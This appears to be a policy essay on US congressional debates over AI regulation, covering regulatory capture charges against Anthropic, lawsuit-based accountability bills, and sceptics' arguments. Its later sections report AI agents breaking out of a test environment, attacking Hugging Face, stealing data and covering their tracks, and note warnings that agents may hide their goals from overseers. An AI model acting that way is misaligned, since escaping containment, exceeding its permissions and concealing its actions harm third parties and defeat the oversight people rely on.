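Hawley was the bluntest of the senators in May 2023. He said that agencies usually get "captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. He conceded that an AI agency might be different, but he preferred to let people sue the companies. He expected capture to come after the rules were written, so his argument applied even if Altman was sincere and the licensing rules were well designed.

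Hawley assumed that the AI companies would be the ones to capture the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central regulator, shares that concern but adds that other groups could capture it too. AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, among others, and all of them have political influence. An agency under their control might harm the AI companies by being much too strict. The paper also points out that capture need not involve corruption.

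Blumenthal was more worried about how Congress would write the rules. He listed market dominance among subjects the hearing had not covered, and warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out competitors. He cited airlines and car makers, among others, as industries where consolidation had reduced competition. He still supported an agency, if it had enough money and scientists.

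Booker found it "terrifying" that so few companies already had so much power over people's lives, and noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI while Google backed Anthropic. Altman agreed that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw danger in this but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. That is a sensible point about enforcement, but it could also lead a regulator to prefer an industry with few companies.

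Later in the hearing, Booker asked whether a few rich companies might use their power to influence Washington. He said a Twinkie costs less than an apple because of "the way the government tips the scales". Altman replied that fear of concentrated power was a large part of why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI, and that many new businesses were building products on its models. Booker doubted that this would spread power very far, since a few companies would still control the underlying technology. His doubt was reasonable, because a business that rents a model from OpenAI depends on OpenAI even if it does well.

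But concentration is an odd reason for Congress to do nothing. The companies that frightened Booker had become dominant without a licensing agency, and he closed by calling for "rules of the road". He also said that most industries resist even reasonable regulation, citing seat-belt laws.

JD Vance went further than Hawley, who had distrusted agencies in general, and treated a company's request for regulation as a warning sign in itself. In May 2023, when Vance was a Republican senator from Ohio, Welch had cited his sponsorship of a railway safety bill as a sign that he accepted regulation could do good. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, Vance worried that if Congress acted hastily on the leading AI companies' warnings, it would help those companies and not consumers. In February 2025, as vice-president, he told an AI summit in Paris that when "a massive incumbent" asks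 for safety regulations, officials ought to ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. That question has to be answered separately for each rule.

### Sacks against Anthropic

The sharpest version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025, he accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that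 Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, 14 times the limit. He also wrote that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to many state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

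The exemption is a strong answer to the claim that the law hurts start-ups, but a weaker one to Sacks's broader complaint. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes that complaint as a fear that state laws would form a "patchwork" and slow the whole country down. But a patchwork would also hurt large companies, so it is not much evidence of a plot by one of them.

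Amodei also argued that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, with tens of thousands using its products, and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". This argument is less convincing because Anthropic has good reason to protect start-ups that buy its model, Claude, but not those that train a competing model or give one away free. Altman had blurred the same distinction when he answered Booker.

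Amodei also wrote that he strongly agreed with Vance and quoted him on getting the most good and the least harm from AI. He did not mention Vance's Paris speech eight months earlier, which sounded much more like Sacks.

Most of the people who joined the argument had a stake in it. Nolan reports that Reid Hoffman, whose investment firm had put money into Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", while Musk, whose company xAI competes with it, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, blamed an "AI safety industrial complex" of advocacy groups, the Baptists in Yandle's terms, for trying to govern the entire country through California. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, because companies also make them when it suits their interests.

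The dispute returned in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tended to concentrate economic power because of the computing it required, and said he wanted rules that left room for models anyone could download. In the argument that followed, Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences,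 and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

Anyone can check Amodei's claim about exemptions against the text of each proposal, unlike most of the argument about his motives. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about someone with so much money at stake. That is fair, but distrusting Amodei does not settle whether the rule is good.

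Kahn compared AI regulation to food safety rules for restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with those rules than small restaurants do, and the rules may reduce the number of restaurants somewhat. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is a little generous to AI regulation, because a city can lose a hundred restaurants without much harm to competition, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. But it does show why a self-interested request can still be right, since hygiene inspections would prevent just as much food poisoning if a chain had asked for them in order to burden a smaller competitor.

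### What researchers have found

Research on AI policy supports the fear of overly strict rules less than the politicians' statements might suggest. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted this was happening. Most did not believe the companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

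The sample was small, and it left out anyone then working for a company that develops such models. One of the doubters' reasons is also weaker now. A think tank executive said AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. By August 2026, Kahn was reporting that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year. With that much to lose, Anthropic has a better reason to want protection than it had in early 2024.

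Wei and colleagues also noted, citing press reports, that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. The reports describe companies asking for rules and then working to weaken them. That would be evidence of insincerity, but nearly the opposite of the kind Sacks alleged when he accused Anthropic of frightening the government into strict rules.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger and more recent study published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, had similar findings. The researchers sorted the methods of capture into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and they used the term broadly enough to include companies that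 break or evade existing laws. Even so, the instances mostly show companies resisting rules. Lawmakers who reject all AI regulation for fear of capture may therefore give much of the industry what it wants.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies gained influence mainly by shaping what policymakers talked about. Fifteen of the 17 interviews covered this, and 13 covered direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the same kind of influence in six of the Senate subcommittee's hearings from 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies developing it serve the national interest. She also read Altman's concern for small companies as an appeal to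 the American dream, and observed that the largest technology companies buy start-ups or hire away their founders.

Her study shows that senators and executives used similar language, but not always that the senators got it from the executives. In one of her examples, both Booker and Nvidia's Dally used the metaphor of a genie out of its bottle, though Booker used it in May 2023, four months before Dally testified. Her evidence is stronger where senators repeated a company's hopes without the qualifications. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer or help with climate change, but in July Blumenthal included both in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

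Another theory is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this theory on 2,664 public comments on AI that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to federal agencies. They counted the sources each comment cited and adjusted for its length. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. But these comments went to agencies, not to Congress, and counting citations doesn't measure what companies tell senators in private.

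## The view that courts should hold AI companies to account

Hawley wanted to avoid the danger of regulatory capture by relying on lawsuits instead of an agency. Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, he asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" According to Hendrix's transcript, he proposed a federal law that would let anyone harmed by generative AI take evidence to court, alone or in a class action. His examples were people who had received false medical or election information.

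Lawyers call this a private right of action, because injured people can sue without waiting for an official to act. Courts are harder for a company to capture than an agency, because it can spend years cultivating one regulator, but not hundreds of judges who hear many kinds of cases, or jurors who serve for a single trial. The company could still lobby for exemptions while Congress writes the statute, so a private right of action would reduce the risk of capture without eliminating it.

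Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" He said that many existing laws covered technology that harms someone. He was largely right, since people can sue under state law over careless conduct and defective products. Hawley's point was that no federal statute guaranteed people the right to sue an AI company. Altman agreed that clearer laws would be good.

A class action lets people with similar claims sue together, which matters when each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The companies' terms of use could hinder such suits. Many consumer businesses require customers to take every dispute to private arbitration individually, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced these clauses since 2011. Congress could override them, but only explicitly. Hawley also wanted to rule out any protection under Section 230, which he thought would be "easy" to do.

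IBM resisted his idea less than it had resisted licensing. Blumenthal connected it with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and Montgomery said "that's exactly right". She added that companies are already responsible if they discriminate in lending or hiring, whether they relied on a person or an AI tool.

Marcus, the main sceptic, said the plan would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and that litigation could take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley gave a better reply when he asked, "How would IBM like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars?" His point was that a company reacts to the threat of a lawsuit before anyone files one.

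The threat of being sued does deter companies, but delay weakens it. An executive who expects a verdict in ten years may have left by then, and a start-up may have closed. Companies also need to know which conduct will cost them money. With a new technology, they learn this mainly from the first decided cases, so slow courts leave them uncertain for years.

Marcus also said that the law had gaps, which the threat of damages does not fill. He gave the example of a foreign actor who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. The public may be much worse off, but hardly anyone could show that they were individually harmed and identify a defendant whom an American court could reach. Marcus wanted litigation to remain available alongside the pre-release review he had already proposed.

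### Bad medical advice

Hawley's example of medical misinformation is a good test of the idea. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to double the dose of his heart medicine, and he ends up in hospital. He knows he was harmed, he has a record of the conversation, and the developer can afford to pay him. He would still have to prove that the advice caused his illness and, under an ordinary negligence rule, that a careful company would have prevented it. To prove the second point, he would probably need the company's testing records, which a court can order it to hand over.

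State law already gives people harmed by AI a chance to sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The ruling supports Altman's answer to Hawley, at least for harms to individuals.

Lawsuits deter companies more when more victims use them. In a hypothetical case, bad advice from one chatbot seriously injures 100 people a year, with average losses of $2 million. If all of them sue and win, the company pays $200 million, so it would save money by spending $50 million to prevent the injuries. If only one in ten wins, the company expects to pay $20 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. A guaranteed route into court would help by raising the share of victims who recover damages. Class actions suit cases such as a privacy breach that affects millions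 of people in the same way. They would help less here because each patient has a different illness and had a different conversation with the chatbot.

Marcus said medical advice needed "really tight regulation", because the systems make things up and give some bad advice. He also worried about people using chatbots as therapists. A regulator could require tests before patients are hurt. Courts can compensate injured patients, which a licence cannot do, so the two remedies work reasonably well together.

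### A catastrophe no company could pay for

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and asked when each works better. His analysis favours Hawley's view when a company understands a risk better than officials do, because it then makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay for any harm that results. But Shavell also showed that liability deters too little when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it may escape a lawsuit.

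The first problem is extreme for AI catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that costs $20 billion and halves the risk would spare the public $50 billion a year in expected harm but save the company only $2.5 billion. The company would turn it down, even with perfect courts and no delay. Hawley's $100 billion lawsuit would deter IBM, but a $10 trillion lawsuit would deter it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

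There may also be nobody to sue, or no way to trace a pathogen back to the model that helped make it. In the worst cases that Amodei and Bengio described, compensation would be irrelevant.

One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer would charge more for a riskier model, so the company would pay for the risk before any accident. Nuclear power, Graham's favourite comparison, already has a version of this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a large accident they must all pay into a common fund. Together these cover about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that level, so even this scheme does not cover the worst case.

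AI would be harder to insure because insurers don't have decades of accident data to set prices. Compulsory insurance would also bring back much of what Hawley disliked about licensing, because insurers could keep a company out of the market by refusing to cover its models.

The other proposal would make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a 2024 paper that courts should award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into a hospital network and does $10 million of damage. If the evidence shows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same fault would have caused $10 trillion in harm, the court would add $1 billion, which a large company can pay.

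This approach is the most promising answer to the problem of unpayable damages, but it works only if a warning accident comes first. A court would also have to decide on the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the experts who testified in 2023 could not have supplied such a number. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are a hundred times the compensation.

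### Removing the Section 230 shield

Hawley and Blumenthal began with a narrower bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which they introduced in June 2023. According to the Benton Institute's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, the bill would have removed AI companies' Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions involving generative AI. It also would have let people harmed by generative AI models sue the companies in state or federal court.

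The senators' main example was the deepfake, a realistic false image of a real person. In remarks carried by KTTN, a Missouri radio station, Hawley imagined a company using pictures of his three children to make an exploitative video. He said he wanted to be able to sue and was "not gonna wait for some government agency to do anything".

Even if the bill removed a company's immunity, a victim would still have to show that the company broke some other law. The bill would mostly have settled whether Section 230 applied to chatbots, which Marcus said in May that nobody really knew. If Altman was right that Section 230 did not apply, the bill would have changed little for OpenAI, making it a modest test of whether the Senate would act.

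In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill died when that Congress ended. Cruz's objection was consistent with the light-touch approach he defended as chairman in 2025.

By then Hawley no longer treated lawsuits as a substitute for an agency, since the framework he and Blumenthal published in September 2023 combined a right to sue with licensing. In July 2025 the two senators proposed another right to sue, this time over personal data and creative works. Blumenthal said in the announcement from Hawley's office that consumers needed their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

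### The AI LEAD Act

At the end of September 2025, Durbin and Hawley then introduced a broader bill, the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act, which would classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from his Senate office, Hawley said parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car if it injures a child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

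The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could all sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary. They could bring four kinds of claim against a developer:

- The design was defective.
- The developer failed to warn of a danger.
- The product broke an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about it.
- The product was unreasonably dangerous because of a defect.

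Victims must prove different things under these claims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes language that makes a developer liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one linked closely enough to the harm for the law to count it. The man with the heart medicine would have to show what a careful developer would have done. But Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) also lists strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. The law firm adds that deployers, the businesses that use a developer's system, could be liable if they misused it or modified it without permission. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

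That last condition helps a hospital that bought a faulty chatbot. It also protects the patient, because the hospital stays in the case if the developer has gone bankrupt, although the hospital could not pay for a catastrophe either.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The concern about economic harm is plausible, since the bill's definition of AI systems covers software that merely assists with decisions. But the bill is less unusual than the criticism suggests. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces it in part to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. The drafters replaced "manufacturing" with wording about developing a system and kept familiar ideas, such as whether a reasonable alternative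 design existed.

The executives' warnings had little to do with the AI LEAD Act. Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about harm to their children. Its findings, in the text on congress.wiki, mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. Senators had looked for identifiable victims like these in May 2023. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will die unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

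### Agents that attack other people's computers

A year after introducing the AI LEAD Act, Hawley applied the same principle to AI agents that attack outside computer systems, a problem much closer to loss of control. The Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired held a hearing on these attacks on 30 September 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, and they tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

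Hawley had sent Altman a letter with 16 questions about the attack, in which he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also invited Altman to testify. Altman declined, and a spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation only the Friday before (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

At the hearing, Hawley described AI agents as products. If one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, quotes him complaining that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then immediately deny responsibility for it. He also accused them of wanting to write the regulations themselves and of seeking an antitrust exemption, and he rejected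 both ideas.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought civil courts could probably handle cases involving AI agents, because centuries-old principles of liability are flexible and the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law is less adaptable, because prosecutors in some hacking cases must prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. If nobody told an agent to break into Hugging Face, it is unclear whose intent prosecutors could prove.

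Ohm suggested changing the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so that victims of an attack by an AI agent could sue the agent's developer or deployer. He recommended strict liability for deaths and serious injuries.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, took up the hacking law in their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced the next day. By one account, it would create civil and criminal liability for operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage, and for developers who fail to install reasonable safeguards and who know, or should know, that their agent can hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both groups. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

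"Should know" is easier to prove than "reckless" design, the standard Hawley had used two days before the announcement. A reckless person ignores a risk he is aware of, while someone who should have known may only have been careless, so prosecutors would not have to prove what executives had in mind. But carelessness is a severe basis for a prison sentence, and the developer of any capable coding model would find it hard to deny knowing that the model could hack.

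The other Republicans at the hearing were mostly worried about China. Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to stay competitive, and Roll Call described Hawley as at odds with much of his party. Competition with China is a weaker objection to liability than to licensing, because under liability a developer can release its models without permission and is responsible only if its agents cause harm. Fear of lawsuits can still slow a careful company, particularly if it cannot predict what its agents will do.

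The technical witnesses raised a more serious difficulty, though not as an objection to Hawley. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that future agents might hide their goals and actions to avoid being caught. Victims cannot sue over an attack they never trace to an agent. Ohm told the senators that no law required AI companies to report when someone hacked or misused their most advanced models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs to outsiders. Liability would work much better if companies had a duty to disclose incidents, but someone, most likely an agency, would have to enforce it.

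Accounts differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Edward Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it, and Hawley's own release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". The bill had not become law by early December.

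### Trahan's draft and the White House

By the autumn of 2026, opponents of new regulation were also praising lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and Sacks argued existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Altman had given Hawley a similar answer in 2023. Hawley wanted a statute so that people could sue, whereas the administration treated people's ability to sue as a reason not to pass one.

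The administration's position depends on existing law being good enough, which legal experts doubted. Stanciuc reports that, besides the problem of intent, it is unclear whether the developer of an agent or the business using it would be to blame. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the strictest proposal on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters because the victim of a rogue agent may never have used the product or agreed to its terms. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

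Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not negligent, suits a technology whose makers cannot fully predict it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that follows the industry's best practices may owe nothing, even if those practices are poor. Strict liability makes the developer consider whether to release an AI agent at all. According to a Barnes & Thornburg summary, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 proposes a milder rule, a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. But strict liability also makes a developer pay for accidents that no precaution could have prevented, which a small company may not survive, and it cannot make any company pay more than it has.

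Trahan released her text as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Like a framework, it has no bill number.

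## The view that the warnings are overstated or the rules too costly

The lawmakers who wanted licences and those who wanted lawsuits all thought AI was dangerous enough to need a new federal law. Others in Washington disagreed because they thought the danger was imaginary, expected Congress to write bad rules, or feared that any slowdown would let China take the lead.

Politicians often make these arguments together. Cruz made all of them in a July 2024 statement, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. But a reply to one may not answer the others. Better drafting might answer the complaint that Congress is clumsy, but it wouldn't help if an AI takeover is a fantasy, because then even a cheap safety rule would waste money. The China argument could hold even if the danger were real and the rule were good.

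### Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Associated Press, *Trump calls rogue AI concerns a 'sick conspiracy'*, 2026). He offered no evidence about AI systems. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

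Durbin had noticed the same oddity in May 2023, when he couldn't recall large corporations ever pleading for regulation. He saw it as a reason to take the companies seriously, while Trump found it suspicious. Trump's premise that the rules would bankrupt the companies supports Durbin's view. If it is true, the executives have little to gain by asking for the rules, and the simplest explanation is that they are frightened.

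Cruz avoided this problem because he thought the rules would protect "large, powerful, incumbent companies from competition", which would give the executives a selfish motive. But he and Trump cannot both be right about what the same rules would do to OpenAI and Anthropic. Durbin's inference is also limited because frightened executives can still be wrong.

Cruz made a better case than Trump against the danger itself. He said in 2024 that the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that "we've never actually seen such damage from AI". That fairly described the evidence at the time. Even Amodei's 2023 warning about biological risks extrapolated from models that gave only partial help. Cruz preferred narrow laws against harms that already had victims, and he helped pass one, the Take It Down Act. The act, which he wrote with Klobuchar, requires online platforms to remove sexual images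 of real people, including AI fakes, when the victims ask. In January 2026, Kraus called it the only major AI bill that Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release (*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*).

Waiting for victims makes sense for fake images, but not for an irreversible catastrophe. There, it is reasonable to look for smaller accidents with the same cause, and some happened in 2026. The best known was the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that such hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what these agents could do to the country's computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

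The attack shows that agents can enter outside systems without their developer intending it, but it fell far short of destroying humanity. Amodei tried to connect the two by forecasting that within six to twelve months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That period runs from March to September 2027, so people can roughly check the forecast. But a year without incident would not prove Amodei wrong, because he was describing what could happen "without the necessary guardrails". Better evidence would be how often agents escape during tests, how far they get before anyone stops them, and whether newer models escape more or less often. The companies hold most of these records. Ohm told senators that no law required them to report such incidents, so sceptics who want evidence have good reason to support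 a reporting law.

Trump did not always act as if there were nothing to worry about. He wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and the Associated Press notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That is an argument about who should control AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

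### Whether Congress would make things worse

Kennedy briefly made the argument about competence in 2023, when he asked the witnesses to assume that Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it harmfully anyway. He was asking for better ideas, not arguing for inaction. At the same hearing, Durbin, who welcomed regulation, said of Congress and rapid technological change, "We're not designed for that," according to Hendrix's transcript.

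Mike Johnson, the Louisiana Republican who was Speaker of the House in 2026, used a similar argument to explain why the House would not act. His view mattered more than most because the Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Johnson would have called members back from recess "if we had a solution". But he thought the companies had "very different ideas on what the guardrails should be", and that Congress was "less qualified" than the companies to understand the technology.

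There is a good argument for this view. Repealing a bad statute is as hard as passing a good one, so a rule written for the models of 2026 might still bind developers in 2030. Some of the harm would also go unnoticed. Cruz, in *Will AI's future be American?*, cites AI tools in Britain that he credits with helping to triple the share of stroke patients who regained their independence. If a rule kept such a tool out of American hospitals, the patients would probably never know what they had missed and would not complain to their senators.

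Johnson instead wanted to leave the matter to the companies. "They can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, adding that they should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). This does not address the main reason a company might ask for a law. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its rivals. If it agrees with them to slow down together, it may break antitrust law, from which Hawley had rejected an exemption.

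Yet in the same remarks Johnson said that "you need independent auditors" and that developers had to be transparent. Outside audits were also one of Altman's three requests in 2023, but the two men differed on compulsion. On 29 September, hours before AI executives met Trump at the White House, Johnson told CNBC that he hoped the guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *I hope it's voluntary*). After the meeting, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026).

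Supporters of regulation can answer part of the argument about competence by pointing to thresholds, since a mistaken rule does much less damage if it covers half a dozen developers than if it covers every hospital that uses a chatbot. Altman's 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models, and the California law that Anthropic supported exempts smaller companies.

Officials could still set a threshold in the wrong place, and a rule that delays a frontier model also delays the many businesses that build products on it.

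Evidence on the cost of regulation is thin. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said government regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American developers. The gap supports Cruz's view that Europe regulates more heavily. But the United States had no general AI law at the time, so the American figure suggests either that older rules cause much of the delay or that companies readily blame regulation. Congress cannot use either explanation to estimate how much a safety test for a few frontier models would cost.

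Cruz relied more on a historical comparison. At two summits reported in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one was now more than 50% larger. He blamed Europe's habit of requiring approval in advance, which is also how licensing works. But he named shale oil and gas as the other cause of the gap, which has nothing to do with AI policy. Kraus adds that most of the major European technology rules came after American companies already dominated. He thinks Cruz has a stronger point about the 27 sets of national rules that a European start-up must deal with when it expands.

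### Cruz's waivers for AI developers

Cruz's own proposal, the SANDBOX Act, would exempt companies from existing federal agency rules. Introduced in September 2025, it is named after the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company tries out a product under relaxed rules while officials watch.

As Kraus describes it, a company would apply to waive a federal regulation that stood in its way and explain how it would reduce any foreseeable risks. The agency responsible for the regulation would decide. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose decision would be final. A waiver would last up to two years, and the company could ask for four renewals, for a possible total of ten years. Each year, the White House office would also recommend regulations for Congress to change permanently. Congress could make those changes by a simple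 majority in both chambers, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

The rules likely to be waived are fairly ordinary. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the rule requiring lenders to explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Other rules assume that every vehicle has a human driver. The programme could not waive statutes or state laws, and it could not take away anyone's right to sue.

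Cruz argued that Congress would then regulate "based on evidence" instead of fear. His argument has some merit because companies with waivers would have to report unexpected incidents as well as benefits, so officials would learn about harms they might otherwise miss. But the evidence would come from companies that had asked to be exempt from a rule, and a White House eager for growth could overrule the agency that knew the risks best.

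The bill also has little to do with what Altman and Amodei warned about. It covers federal regulations that hinder the use of AI, and in September 2025 no federal regulation required safety tests for frontier models. A waiver could make it easier to sell an AI loan officer, but it wouldn't stop an agent from escaping its developer's computers.

### Competition with China

The argument about China is harder to dismiss because people can make it while accepting everything the executives said about danger. An American law binds American companies, so if Chinese developers are close behind and continue at full speed, they take the lead and the world gets the dangerous technology anyway. The United States would have given up the benefits without removing the risk. Amodei himself told senators in 2023 that America's adversaries would have AI if America gave it up.

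Cruz also expects AI to carry the values of whichever country wins, and said that if China won, AI would become "a tool for global surveillance and control". Johnson opposed a moratorium on national security grounds, warning that "China will overlap us", a phrase in the headline of *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). Representative Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, also wanted to err on the side of innovation. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reports that a former chief executive of the job site Indeed called Arrington's argument about beating China false.

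A rule's effect on the AI race with China depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the delay the rule causes. In June 2026, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump wrote in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If Trump is right, there is plenty of time for safety tests, while Sacks's estimate leaves some time, but less.

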